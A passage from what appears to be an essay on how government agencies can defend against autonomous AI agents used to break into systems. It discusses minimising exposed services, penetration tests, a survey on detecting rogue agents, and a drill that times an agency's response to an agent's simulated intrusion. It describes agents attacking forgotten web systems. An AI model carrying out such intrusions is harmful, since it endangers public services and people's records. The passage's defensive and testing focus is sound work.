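Agencies can reduce what an agent can reach without first detecting it. Roth's version, "defensive minimalism", would require a justification for every port, plug-in and outside connection. He argues that skilled attackers used to concentrate on valuable targets because their time was scarce, whereas agents can easily search old websites and forgotten addresses that attackers once ignored. The Medicare portal was that kind of target. Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre adds regular penetration tests, which could find flaws in the systems that remain online.

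The firewall at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and the absence of patients' records from the Medicare portal are some evidence that prevention can work. There is much less evidence that agencies can detect an agent and respond quickly. IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent* reports a survey by WanAware, a company that sells monitoring software, in which nine in ten IT leaders said they could root out rogue agents, but only 26 per cent thought they could measure the agents' impact within minutes. The survey measured only how confident the leaders were, and Services Australia might have been just as confident in May.

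Agencies could get better evidence from their own systems. A department could build a copy of a public website, have an agent try to break into it without the staff on duty knowing in advance, and time the first alert, the decision and the disconnection. If the agent finished before anyone noticed, the department would need to improve its alarms. If nobody responded to the alert for an hour, it would need to change who has the authority to act.
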